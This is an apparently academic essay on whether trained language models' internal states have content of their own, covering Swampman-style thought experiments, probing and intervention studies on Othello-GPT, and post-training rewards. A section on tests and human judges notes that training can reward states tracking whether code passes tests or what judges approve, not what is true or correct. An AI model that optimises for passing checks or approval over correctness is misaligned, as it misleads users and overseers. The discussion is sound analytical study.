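In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training can give a language model's states content, and they discuss two machine versions of the Swampman story. In one, "Swamp LLM", a model goes through normal pre-training and post-training, while a second, untrained model has random starting weights that happen to equal the first model's final weights. This coincidence is as unlikely as Swampman's creation. Even a tiny network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, a number with more than 4,800 digits.

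Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the untrained model's states have no content. When the model first appears, nothing in the world has influenced its states and no process has selected them for anything, so there is no objective basis for counting some outputs as correct and others as mistakes. They add that even brief training would begin to provide this basis.

The lack of functions is the more important reason, because once the untrained model reads some text about dogs, its activations will carry information about the topic, just as the trained model's do. If people use it as a chatbot, it may also have deployment functions, but the content these provide seems to be derived.

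This verdict creates a problem for anyone who studies networks. The two models would give the same probabilities for every prompt, and every probe and intervention would give the same results in both. So no experiment on the networks alone could show that one had states with content and the other didn't. Researchers would also need to know how each network got its weights.

In "Lucky Pre-Training", both models have a history. One has had pre-training and post-training, while the other has had only pre-training but happens to end up with the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the lucky model can have whatever content about the world pre-training provides, if any, but not the content that the ordinary model's states got from post-training.

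Two identical networks could then differ in which of their activations have content, even though both learned from text. It would be hard to tell which activations these are, because post-training adjusts the same weights that pre-training has already shaped. Such a difference is most plausible for a state that didn't help to predict text during pre-training. If the state did help, pre-training may have kept it for that reason, and it could have content of its own.

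### Copied, distilled and edited weights

When a company copies a file of weights to another computer, the copy matches the original because it was made from the original, so if the original weights had been different, the copied ones would have been too. Swampman has no such connection with Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that no machine copied Davidson and that the resemblance is a coincidence.

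Copying matters in Millikan's theory, since hearts have functions because of what the hearts they descend from did. It is reasonable to infer that copied weights can inherit functions in the same way, although she was not writing about neural networks. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly hold that an image-handling system that connects a new visual component to a language model whose weights stay fixed inherits any content the language model already had. Without inheritance, historical theories would barely apply to the models people use, because almost all of those models run on copied weights.

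Distillation is harder to classify. Developers typically train a smaller model, the student, to give the same outputs as a larger one, the teacher. The student usually has its own weights, which change when its outputs differ from the teacher's. It therefore has a training history, but it copies the teacher's outputs rather than the teacher's internal states.

This paragraph is again an inference. On a theory like Shea's, the student's states get their content from whatever explains its success in training, where success means matching the teacher. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital. A teacher that still answered "Warsaw" would reward the student for the same answer, so the student's state may represent what the teacher would say instead of where the capital is. If the teacher is usually right, the student might match it by tracking the facts, and its states could then represent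 them. But they wouldn't have this content simply because the teacher's states had it.

Researchers can also edit weights directly, for example to make a model answer "Kraków". Papineau discusses a similar case from David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in which a surgeon replaces damaged brain tissue with a silicon implant. A technician designed the implant to restore the patient's beliefs, so its function comes from the technician's purposes. A replica that formed by chance would have no such function, but the patient would have no reason to complain if the surgeon used it by mistake.

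By analogy, a deliberate edit can have a function that comes from the editor, and any content that depends on this function alone is derived. But the rest of the network keeps its own history, which may matter more. On Millikan's theory, an established mapping rule gives content even to a new bee dance. If an edit changes which city a state stands for under a rule that training established, the new state might have original content in the same way. The difficulty is that an evolved mechanism produces the bee's dance, whereas the editor has partly replaced the mechanism that produces the model's state. If the researcher instead writes an entire network by hand, there is no earlier rule, and its states have only derived content.

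## Whether trained networks contain and use information about the world

Most theories of content require, in some form, that a state carry information about something and that the system use that information. Experiments on a network can test both conditions, though they can't reveal how the network got its weights. Language models trained only on text might fail the first condition, since they have had no contact with most of what people write about.

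### A link through words

Bender and Koller thought that their octopus, which knows about coconuts only from the islanders' messages, would sometimes give itself away, for example by having nothing sensible to say when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and retells the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect. The objection still applies to this octopus, because its good answers could come from patterns in the messages alone. Harnad made a similar point in 1990 about a system that knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up a word leads only to more words.

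A possible reply is that the link to coconuts is indirect, since a model's state might correlate with the word "coconut" and the word might correlate with coconuts. Williams sees a large obstacle to this reply, because people often write about things that are absent, past, imaginary or false. For example, an islander may mention coconuts most often when she has run out of them.

This is a serious problem if the state is supposed to carry the information that a coconut is nearby, but it matters less for general facts. Coconuts float, which is why the islanders write that they do. If coconuts sank, the messages would be different, so what the octopus has learned depends partly on how coconuts behave. Similarly, nobody alive today saw Krakatoa erupt in 1883, but people have beliefs about the eruption because of a long chain of reports, and a model trained on those reports is at the end of the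 same chain.

Reports carry more information when they are independent. Suppose a ship is equally likely to have sunk or not, and three witnesses are each right 80% of the time. If all three independently say it sank, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 that it did. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1. Writers often copy one another, so a claim that appears in a million documents may have only a few independent sources. Text can still carry information in the weak, statistical sense, but it would rarely meet Dretske's original requirement that the probability be one.

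Testimony shows that words can convey information, but not that a system could get all its concepts from words, as the octopus would have to. Someone who reads about Krakatoa has usually seen hills and smoke, and she builds her idea of the eruption partly from these.

Cameras and robot bodies connect a system to the world more directly than text does. A photograph of a coconut normally depends on a coconut, whatever anyone writes about it, and a robot that reaches for a cup either grasps it or misses. Tools are a mixed case, because a model that looks up a web page gets only more text, but that text can reflect events that happened after the model's training ended.

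Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a system's states to have content of their own. They are right that these aren't sufficient, because a state could carry information from a camera without affecting anything the system does. Images also raise the problem of distance again. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, and the correlation doesn't favour any one of these over the others.

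### Why a successful probe isn't enough

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue many kinds of information in networks' activations, from parts of speech to sentence length. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that deciding what these findings prove still requires care.

A probe may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the network. Suppose a network's activations stored only the moves of a chess game so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules from its own training and work out where every piece stood, even if the network had never done so. Linear probes are less able to do this because they only take weighted sums of the activations. Researchers can also train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. If it does almost as well there, the original network's training contributed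 little to the result.

The property may also be a by-product of something else. Suppose a model is given "The doctor told the patient he was unwell" and answers that the doctor was unwell, but names the patient when "he" becomes "she". We might suspect that it represents the doctor as male. A probe for gender could easily succeed on the activation for "doctor", because "doctor" and "he" often occur together in text. But the model might not use this information to produce its answer.

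The information that internal states carry also doesn't explain mistakes. Baker and colleagues describe someone who puts on glasses that flip the image reaching her eyes, then reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about where things are as before, since each location still produces a different state. To explain why she reaches the wrong way, we have to look at how the rest of her brain uses those states.

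### Harding's three tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three conditions for an activation in a language model to represent a property. The activation must carry information about the property, later layers must use this information for some task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property.

A probe is enough for the test of information. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activation, the mutual information between them is

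*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before we look at the activation, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average error, measured as −log *p* for the correct answer, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. Suppose that half the subjects in a set of sentences are singular and half are plural, so that *H*(*Z*) is one bit. If a probe's average error is 0.2 bits, then the activation carries at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

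To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers intervene to remove it and see whether the model gets worse in the expected way. Harding considers a model that fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and prefers "waves" to "wave". If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should make the two verbs about equally probable. A switch to the past tense would not show that the model had used it. The intervention should also leave other information intact, since the model might otherwise fail only because it had lost information about the grammar of the whole sentence.

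The test for misrepresentation starts with a model's mistake. Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects this is because one of its activations represents "waltzes" as a verb. She can change the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing anything else. If the model then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the result supports her explanation.

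Strictly, these tests require an intervention to work for every plausible way the later layers might read the activation and to preserve every other property. No experiment can check all of this, so Harding treats the strength of the evidence as a matter of degree.

The tests also apply only relative to a task the researcher chooses. Harding limits them this way to avoid the question of whether a text-only model can represent things outside text. But the requirement to leave other properties alone matters to that question. To show that a state is about coconuts and not just the word "coconut", researchers would have to change the information it carries about one without changing the information it carries about the other. When two properties are too closely correlated for this, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

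*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts similar conditions for information and use but drops the one for misrepresentation. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation need not require that error be possible. This is reasonable advice for testing, because later layers that rely on imperfect information will sometimes go wrong. Actual cases of misrepresentation are still worth looking for, since they would show whether a mistake came from a false state or from what the later layers did with a true one.

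### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Since a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black and which are white.

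For *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on the move lists of 20 million Othello games. A program generated the games from random legal moves, so they contained no strategy. The network's vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to, and it received no information about the rules or which squares are next to each other. Before training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 93% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 0.01%. Li and colleagues then trained another network on games that never began with one of the possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the result.

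*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Othello-GPT to a crow outside a window. The crow can hear two players call out their moves but can't see the board. If it started calling out legal moves, it would be natural to conclude that the crow was keeping track of the board.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Even in the best layer, linear probes were wrong about 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. More powerful, nonlinear probes were wrong about only 1.7%, against 25.5% for the random network. This difference suggests that the nonlinear probes weren't computing the whole board themselves, although training might just have stored the moves in a form that made the computation easier.

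The intervention dealt with this worry. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations partway through a game, in small steps, until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They did this in several layers because later layers would otherwise have recovered the original board. The altered board had a different set of legal moves. If it had eight, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

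The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the intervention and 2.68 without it. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 errors per position is about six wrong moves per 100 positions. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. This is strong evidence that the network uses its information about the board, because it can't have learned what to do on those boards from games in which they occurred.

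### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why earlier linear probes had failed. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. In the best layer, these probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly.

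The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To recover its colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can do this. The network doesn't need the colour, because a legal move always traps the opponent's discs, whichever colour they are.

Nanda and colleagues could now flip a disc by adding a single pattern to the activations in each layer. There were 0.10 errors per position with this change and 2.72 without it. Their finding also bears on why a state has one content rather than another. An observer could reconstruct the board from either *black* or *mine*, but *mine* describes the state better because it fits how the later layers respond. A researcher who used linear probes only for colours would have wrongly concluded that the network had hardly any information about the board.

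These experiments come close to Harding's test for use, although they replace information instead of removing it. They don't directly test for natural misrepresentation. To do that, researchers would need to find games in which the network misrepresents the board without intervention, then check whether correcting that representation removes its illegal moves. The network trained on random games makes too few mistakes to be a convenient subject. The one Li and colleagues trained on championship games would be better, because its top choice was illegal about 5% of the time.

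It is also unclear whether the states are about a board in the ordinary sense, since a program generated the random games and there was no physical board. The position after each move follows from the list of moves and the rules, so Othello-GPT was tracking a hidden property of its input. This is a good reply to the view that predicting sequences can produce only a record of which tokens tend to follow which. But it doesn't answer the octopus objection, because the properties of coconuts don't follow from the islanders' messages the way an Othello position follows from the moves.

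### How general the board model is

Later work has mostly confirmed that the networks contain information about the board. Part of an Othello board is easy to predict, since an empty square stays empty until someone moves there. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared its probes with a baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour. A linear probe for *mine* and *yours* reached an accuracy of 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) studied seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board without supervision with up to 99% accuracy and finding similar features across the models. They consider this much stronger evidence than the original experiments, but it doesn't show that any of the models uses those features.

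The network probably has more than one way of finding legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the research as showing a two-step procedure, in which the network updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often finds the right moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. Few squares are empty by then, so a simpler method may be enough. The board still matters late in the game, since changing it then left only 0.112 errors per position, compared with 1.988 without the change.

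The most important doubt comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, in which Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks rely on the board when learning new tasks. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks a little further on a few labelled games. Different lists of moves can lead to the same position, so a network that relied on the board should give those lists the same label. It should also often give different labels to lists that lead to different positions.

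Training a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on Othello moves didn't help it treat the same position alike or tell different positions apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 on the first measure, about the same as a network that started from random weights, and 0.62 on the second, compared with 0.84 for the untrained network. Several other types of network improved on the first measure after training, but all of them got worse on the second.

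The networks tended to confuse positions that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one type of network to output the board itself, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had recovered only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. The same study found a more extreme case in a network trained on planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but when the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

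These results are compatible with the interventions, because Li and colleagues showed what a network uses in the task it has learned, while Vafa and colleagues examined what it uses when it starts learning something else. A person might similarly know a city well enough to walk to work but be unable to draw a map of it. The results do make it less clear what the states represent, because a state that keeps mainly what matters for the next move may not represent the whole board.

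*MetaOthello* (2026), which studied networks trained on more than one version of the game, gives some support to the more generous description. Patterns that a probe found for the classic version could also be used to change a network's representation of the board in another version, with about the same accuracy, even though the two versions' patterns were only moderately similar. So at least some of the same states can guide play under different rules.

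### From Othello to language

An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and researchers can check all of them. Nobody could list everything to check for a page of English. Experiments on language models have therefore tested much narrower claims. For example, Chen and colleagues shifted a city's coordinates inside a model and found that the model became worse at naming the city's country.

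Researchers also need ways to find states that they wouldn't have thought to look for, like *mine* and *yours*. By the middle of 2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers could use a method called the sparse autoencoder to pick out features, or separate patterns of activation, in models with billions of weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the features found in a model as it wrote a rhyming couplet. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the end of the first line, before the model had started the second. The model then used them to shape the words leading up to the rhyme. These states concern words that aren't in the text yet, so they aren't just a record of the input. But a rhyme is a fact about words, and a text-only model could handle it without any information about coconuts or cities.

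Behavioural evidence supports a similar conclusion. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (*LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, 2026) described the rules of invented languages to several models, including GPT-4o and Llama, without giving any examples. The rules conflicted with common patterns in ordinary text, and each model answered 50 times for each rule. The models varied a lot, but each rule was clearly followed by at least one of them, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. These results are hard to explain as repetition of familiar word sequences.

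Zimmerman and colleagues didn't examine activations, so their experiment can't show which internal states produced the models' answers. It also tested whether models use information in a prompt, not whether they have information about the world beyond it. Harding's test for misrepresentation could help with both problems. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Researchers could correct the activation that seems responsible and then ask where the Australian parliament meets. If the same change also corrected that answer, and the answers to other questions that depend on the capital, it would be much harder to maintain that the activation only linked two words.

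## What training selects internal states to track

Suppose researchers find an activation that controls a language model's answers about capital cities. It might track the real capitals, the cities that text usually names as capitals, or the answers that people approve of. These nearly always coincide, so experiments on the finished network can rarely show which one the activation tracks. Historical theories of content offer another way to decide, because on these theories a state's content depends on why training produced and kept it.

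*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that models learn to predict tokens throughout training, even when human feedback decides which completion counts as correct. It concludes that if models have any implicit beliefs, these are about correlations between tokens. But being trained to predict tokens doesn't establish this. A brain acts on the outside world almost entirely by contracting muscles, yet hardly anyone thinks brain states are only about muscles.

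In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for a different conclusion by distinguishing proximate from ultimate functions. A heart pumps blood, its ultimate function, by contracting, its proximate function. Similarly, a model might have the ultimate function of describing the world accurately and perform it by predicting tokens, its proximate function. They argue that post-training creates ultimate functions of this kind and, more tentatively, that pre-training sometimes does too.

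### Rewards for accurate answers

Their clearest case is a simplified example of post-training. A model has already learned to predict text and follow instructions. Its developers collect pairs of answers to the same questions, and judges choose the answer in each pair that contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the weights to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable, without moving the model too far from its earlier behaviour. The argument goes as follows:

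1. The judges' choices depend on how the world is, so this training rewards answers for being true.
2. Some of the model's internal states carry information about the world, by way of the text it has read.
3. Training strengthens the influence of these states because the information they carry leads to true answers.
4. If a process keeps a state because it carries certain information, the state has the function of carrying that information.
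5. So these states represent the world, and they misrepresent it when they fail to perform this function.

A model might have a state that carries information about whether a mushroom is poisonous. Answers that depend on this state tend to be true, so judges choose them, and training increases the state's influence. If the state later occurs in response to a question about a harmless mushroom, the state is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that even a model that sometimes makes things up can have states about the world, just as a beaver's splash can represent danger despite many false alarms. They add that rewarding helpful answers also makes success depend on the world, because advice helps people only if it works.

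Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning (further training after pre-training) is a "relatively marginal procedure". Large models could hold impressive conversations without it, and GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. The models' strong performance leads people to ask whether their states mean anything. Grindrod argues that it would be odd if the answer depended on a procedure that contributes so little to that performance.

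Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content is a separate question from how well it performs. Many simple organisms have states with content but do nothing impressive. Dretske's rat also supports their view. Its state already indicated the light before training connected that state to pressing the bar, so a small change can be enough to give a state a new function.

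Training gave a function to the rat's light state but not to its buzzer state. Post-training would likewise give functions only to states that affected the answers judges compared, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their argument covers only subjects where training emphasised accuracy. If the judges compared many answers about medicine and none about medieval farming, the model's states concerning farming may have gained no new function. Those states could still have gained one indirectly, like the chameleon's new skin pattern, if training strengthened a general mechanism for telling reliable claims from unreliable ones.

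Grindrod thinks it is more promising to ask about a model's words than about its internal states. Grindrod proposes a version of the idea that models borrow reference from people, using Gareth Evans's distinction between the producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly, and its consumers, who only draw on what the community knows about it. A language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the further hypothesis that a model's activations refer to things in the world.

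### Truth and approval

The most doubtful claim in the argument from post-training is that the training rewards truth. The procedure takes in a question, two answers and a record of which answer a judge chose, but no facts about mushrooms. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards the beliefs people express in their writing and ratings.

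Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. They choose the true answer in 95 pairs, but a mistaken belief they share leads them to choose the false one in the other 5. A state that tracks what the judges approve of leads to the chosen answer in all 100 pairs, while a state that tracks the truth does so in only 95. If the model has both states and can use either equally easily, training will favour the one that tracks approval.

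The result depends on the judges sharing the same error. If each judge occasionally presses the wrong button by accident, nothing in the questions or answers predicts these mistakes, so no state can reliably do better than one that tracks the truth. But a model can learn to predict a shared misconception, especially if many people have written about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that in the other 95 pairs the judges approved of the answers because they were true. That is correct, but then both truth and approval help explain the model's success, and anyone applying the theory has to choose between them. Shea's theory seems to support choosing approval. True answers are rewarded only because they lead to approval, just as brightness helped his robot only because it correlated with distance. Similarly, the clapping child's task was to make the parent smile, for whatever reason.

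This reasoning may also imply, though, that a rat's task is to produce signals in its own brain, which few people would accept. The rat's learning depends most directly on those signals, and food affects learning only by producing them. One reason to look beyond the signals is that evolution kept them because they accompany food. Human approval also serves a further purpose here, since the developers asked the judges to look for truth. But this purpose comes from the developers' intentions, so any content that depended on it would be at least partly derived.

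Training by human judges therefore supports attributing a content like *what these judges would accept* at least as well as one about the facts. Where judges rarely share mistakes, the difference may be as slight as that between *fly* and *food* as the content of a frog's internal state, but it matters more on subjects where many people are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that text-only models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

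### Tests, proofs and robots

Some rewards don't depend on what anyone thinks of the answer. Developers can run a model's program on a set of tests, or check its proof with a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. Suppose a model chooses between a valid and an invalid proof 100 times, and mathematicians share a mistake that would mislead them in 5 of the cases. The checker accepts only the valid proofs. With this reward, a state that tracks validity leads to a reward in all 100 cases, while one that tracks mathematicians' opinions does so in only 95.

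Tests of programs are usually less strict, because they cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. A program that sorts short lists correctly but fails on long ones will pass tests that use only short lists. Training on such tests rewards a state that tracks whether a program will pass, even where this differs from whether the program works. Proof checkers have a smaller version of this problem, since the theorem someone wrote down may differ slightly from the one they had in mind.

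Learning to track whether proofs are valid or programs work wouldn't give a model states about mushrooms or capital cities. For ordinary objects, a closer equivalent is a robot rewarded only if it picks up a cup. In a 2026 blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robotics models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's parts and records of its movements. They argue that training keeps some states in these models because those states help to choose actions that have the right effects on the world. Their argument is most convincing if the reward depends on those effects. If training only rewards a robot for copying recorded movements, success again means matching an example that somebody chose.

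### Borrowed selection

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training keeps some internal configurations and discards others, but asks what determines which are kept. A frog has to eat the fly it detects, so its success depends on the same part of the world that its signal is about. A language model only has to produce language that satisfies its raters. The raters interact with the world, but the model receives only a number from them. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world derives from theirs.

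It isn't clear why it should matter that a system's standard of success comes from someone else. A sniffer dog works for a treat or a toy, and only its handler wants to find explosives, but the dog still seems to have a state that represents their smell. If the handler gives out treats whenever he *believes* a bag contains explosives, and his posture gives his belief away, the dog might learn to track his posture instead. That problem comes from what the reward depends on, as it did with the judges who shared a mistake, and not from the fact that the handler is the one who wants the explosives found.

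Cojocariu also objects that the dog can smell explosives while the model only reads about them. The frog's detector stops firing if a fly leaves, but no fire controls the model's states now. Fires are only among the distant causes of its weights, because people who had seen fires wrote about them. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. The settlers soon change how they talk about going outside, since going out unprotected would kill them, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. According to Cojocariu, this shows that its states vary with text about a world, and not with the world.

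The Mars example shows less than this. A frog moved to a place where only pellets flew past would keep snapping at them, and Millikan would say that its signal was false. Historical theories take a state's content from earlier successes, so they don't require the state to adapt when its surroundings change. The model's advice might be false on Mars in the same way. But this assumes that the model's states were about fresh air to begin with, which Cojocariu doubts, and the example can't settle that question.

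Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's links to the world depend on people, but point out that most human thoughts about uranium depend on other people too. Rhee (2026) is more cautious in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, arguing that people's dealings with things shape their language, and that training turns relations within the language into numerical relations that affect what a model does. Rhee calls any resulting reference "derivative" because its source is still human practice. Rhee is right that the source is human practice, but that alone doesn't make the content derived in the sense that the content of "%" is.

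### What prediction alone can select

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pre-training should favour states that track the situations behind the text, because there are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations to describe. A hundred reports of a football match may all use different words for the same result. A model could memorise every sequence of words, or it could track the score and use it to predict the next words of each report, which takes far fewer resources. They support this with a mathematical result that reducing prediction error is equivalent to compressing text more efficiently, and the best way to compress text is to exploit whatever structure produced it. The states that training favours would then acquire the function of tracking those situations.

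They treat Othello-GPT as the best example and expect the same in language models only in limited areas, because most text follows few rigid rules. They also suggest that a prompt can set a standard that depends on the world. For example, if a prompt pairs several colour words with numerical coordinates, the right coordinates for "cyan" depend on what cyan looks like. This is harder to accept on a historical theory, because the weights don't change while the model answers, and it isn't obvious what other process could have kept a state because of its past success at the new task.

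Grindrod doubts that pre-training can give a model's states functions that involve the world. A model could learn to continue texts in an elaborate artificial language whose words don't stand for anything, so success at prediction doesn't require any relation between words and things. In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin also held that the prediction task concerns only relations between words, although Grindrod notes that Butlin has since modified his view. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes that a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together until fine-tuning changes what they represent.

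The artificial language shows that success at prediction doesn't guarantee content about the world. A model trained on it might track what produced the texts, namely the rules of an invented grammar. But a match report is partly a product of the match itself, so the example leaves open what a model tracks when real situations helped produce its training text.

### When it pays to keep two situations apart

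A theorem in Dalla Riva (2026), *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, makes the argument from compression more exact. Each possible state of the world gives certain probabilities to the next token in each context. A model may distinguish two world states or merge them by treating them as the same. Dalla Riva proves that, for a given choice of which states to merge, the lowest average error the model can achieve is the sum of two parts. One is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the exact state of the world. The other is the error added by merging, which is zero if the merged states give the same next-token probabilities in every training context, and positive otherwise.

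Suppose it rained at half of all matches. After rain, the words "the pitch was" continue with "wet" 90% of the time and "dry" 10% of the time. When it stays dry, these figures are the other way round. A model that keeps the two cases apart is left with an uncertainty of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

If it merges them, it can do no better than give "wet" and "dry" a probability of 50% each, which leaves an uncertainty of 1 bit. Merging therefore adds about 0.53 bits of uncertainty whenever this context comes up. If the odds were 90 to 10 whether or not it had rained, averaging would leave them unchanged, so merging would add no uncertainty.

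How much merging raises the average prediction loss also depends on how common the context is. If it makes up one in a thousand training contexts, the increase is only about 0.0005 bits. Dalla Riva considers adding a penalty for each distinction a model keeps. With two equally likely states and a penalty of 0.01 bits, keeping rain apart from dry weather would be worthwhile only if the context made up at least about 2% of the training data. A model may therefore lose real distinctions that appear in its training text, because they rarely help it predict.

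Dalla Riva also trained small networks on programs in Lisp, a programming language in which every opening bracket needs a closing one, and tested whether they predicted properly bracketed code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Networks trained only on code without brackets scored about zero (−0.002). The score rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the Lisp code in training kept its brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did. The training code was not labeled as balanced or unbalanced, so prediction alone can teach a network to respond to a global property of its input. Dalla Riva expects prediction to work less well for the validity of proofs or the correctness of programs, which often make little difference to the next token. Rewards from tests and proof checkers could then train a model to track distinctions it had not learned from prediction.

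The theorem requires the best possible model to distinguish states of the world that lead to different text, and Dalla Riva counts cultural and informational conditions, such as what people believe about the weather, among those states. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a good predictor tracks the weather itself. Suppose a match was dry and every reporter copied a false story about rain. If the resulting text was just like the text about a wet match, the model could treat the two matches as the same without predicting any worse. It would have to distinguish two dry matches if a false story about rain had spread after only one of them.

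So the theorem identifies the distinctions a model needs, but it doesn't determine whether they are about rain or reports of rain. It also defines what a model distinguishes by the model's outputs, so it can't show that a particular activation has the content. It describes the lowest possible error, which actual training may never reach.

In at least some cases, the answer to Millikan's question of what explains past successes can include facts about the world as well as patterns in text. Suppose a reporter, a groundsman and a spectator all wrote about the mud without reading one another. A model that had read two of their accounts could predict the third because the rain had affected all three. An explanation of its success in terms of words alone would leave out why the accounts agreed. If the three had copied an invented story, the story rather than the weather would explain the agreement.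 Shared errors among judges have the same effect, because in both cases a human belief explains the model's success better than the facts do. Whether a pre-trained state represents the world or patterns in text may therefore depend on where the relevant text came from, and a single answer for all such states is too simple.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

All of this assumes that training selects states in a sense that can give them functions. The procedure that adjusts the weights is usually gradient descent. For a weight *w* and an error *E*, its rule is

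new *w* = *w* − *η* × d*E*/d*w*.

Here *η* sets the size of the step, and d*E*/d*w* is the rate at which the error changes with the weight. If *w* is 0.5, *η* is 0.1 and d*E*/d*w* is −2, the new weight is 0.7. This step changes a single network without any competition between networks, whereas natural selection works on a population whose members vary, inherit their traits and leave different numbers of descendants. Dalla Riva therefore treats gradient descent in a single training run as a kind of development, like the growth of one organism. On this view, selection acts on whole models, which developers copy, modify, distil or abandon according to how well they perform.

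Coelho Mollo and Millière call training a form of selection through learning, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes it the same way. The word "selection" matters less than whether a state's past effects explain why the network still has it. Learning can meet this condition without a population of competitors. Conditioning changed the connections in Dretske's rat without competition from other rats, and gradient descent also strengthens a connection according to its effect on the error.

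Unlike trial and error, gradient descent calculates what a small change *would* do, so it can begin to build a state before that state has contributed to a success. The state's past effects can't explain why it first appeared, but they can explain why it lasts. This is clearest in training with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A connection then tends to fade unless training keeps strengthening it because it helps reduce the error. Reinforcement learning is closer to trial and error, because the model produces various answers and training makes the successful ones more probable.

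Not everything that survives training has a function. Gradient descent changes all the weights together, and some of the resulting patterns may be by-products, as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood. An intervention can show that a finished network uses a state, but not that training kept the state because of that use. Copies of the network saved during training, which developers often keep, would provide better evidence. Researchers could use them to check whether a state was already reducing errors before training strengthened it, and on which kinds of text.

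Selection among whole models is a less promising source of original content, because developers choose models for their own purposes. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* raises the role of such intentions as one of its questions. It is the abstract of a talk on Word2Vec, a 2013 method that turns words into lists of numbers. Word2Vec is a useful test because it has no fine-tuning, so any function its lists have beyond predicting which words occur together must come from the text or from the purposes of the people who designed and used the method.

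### What to call a feature

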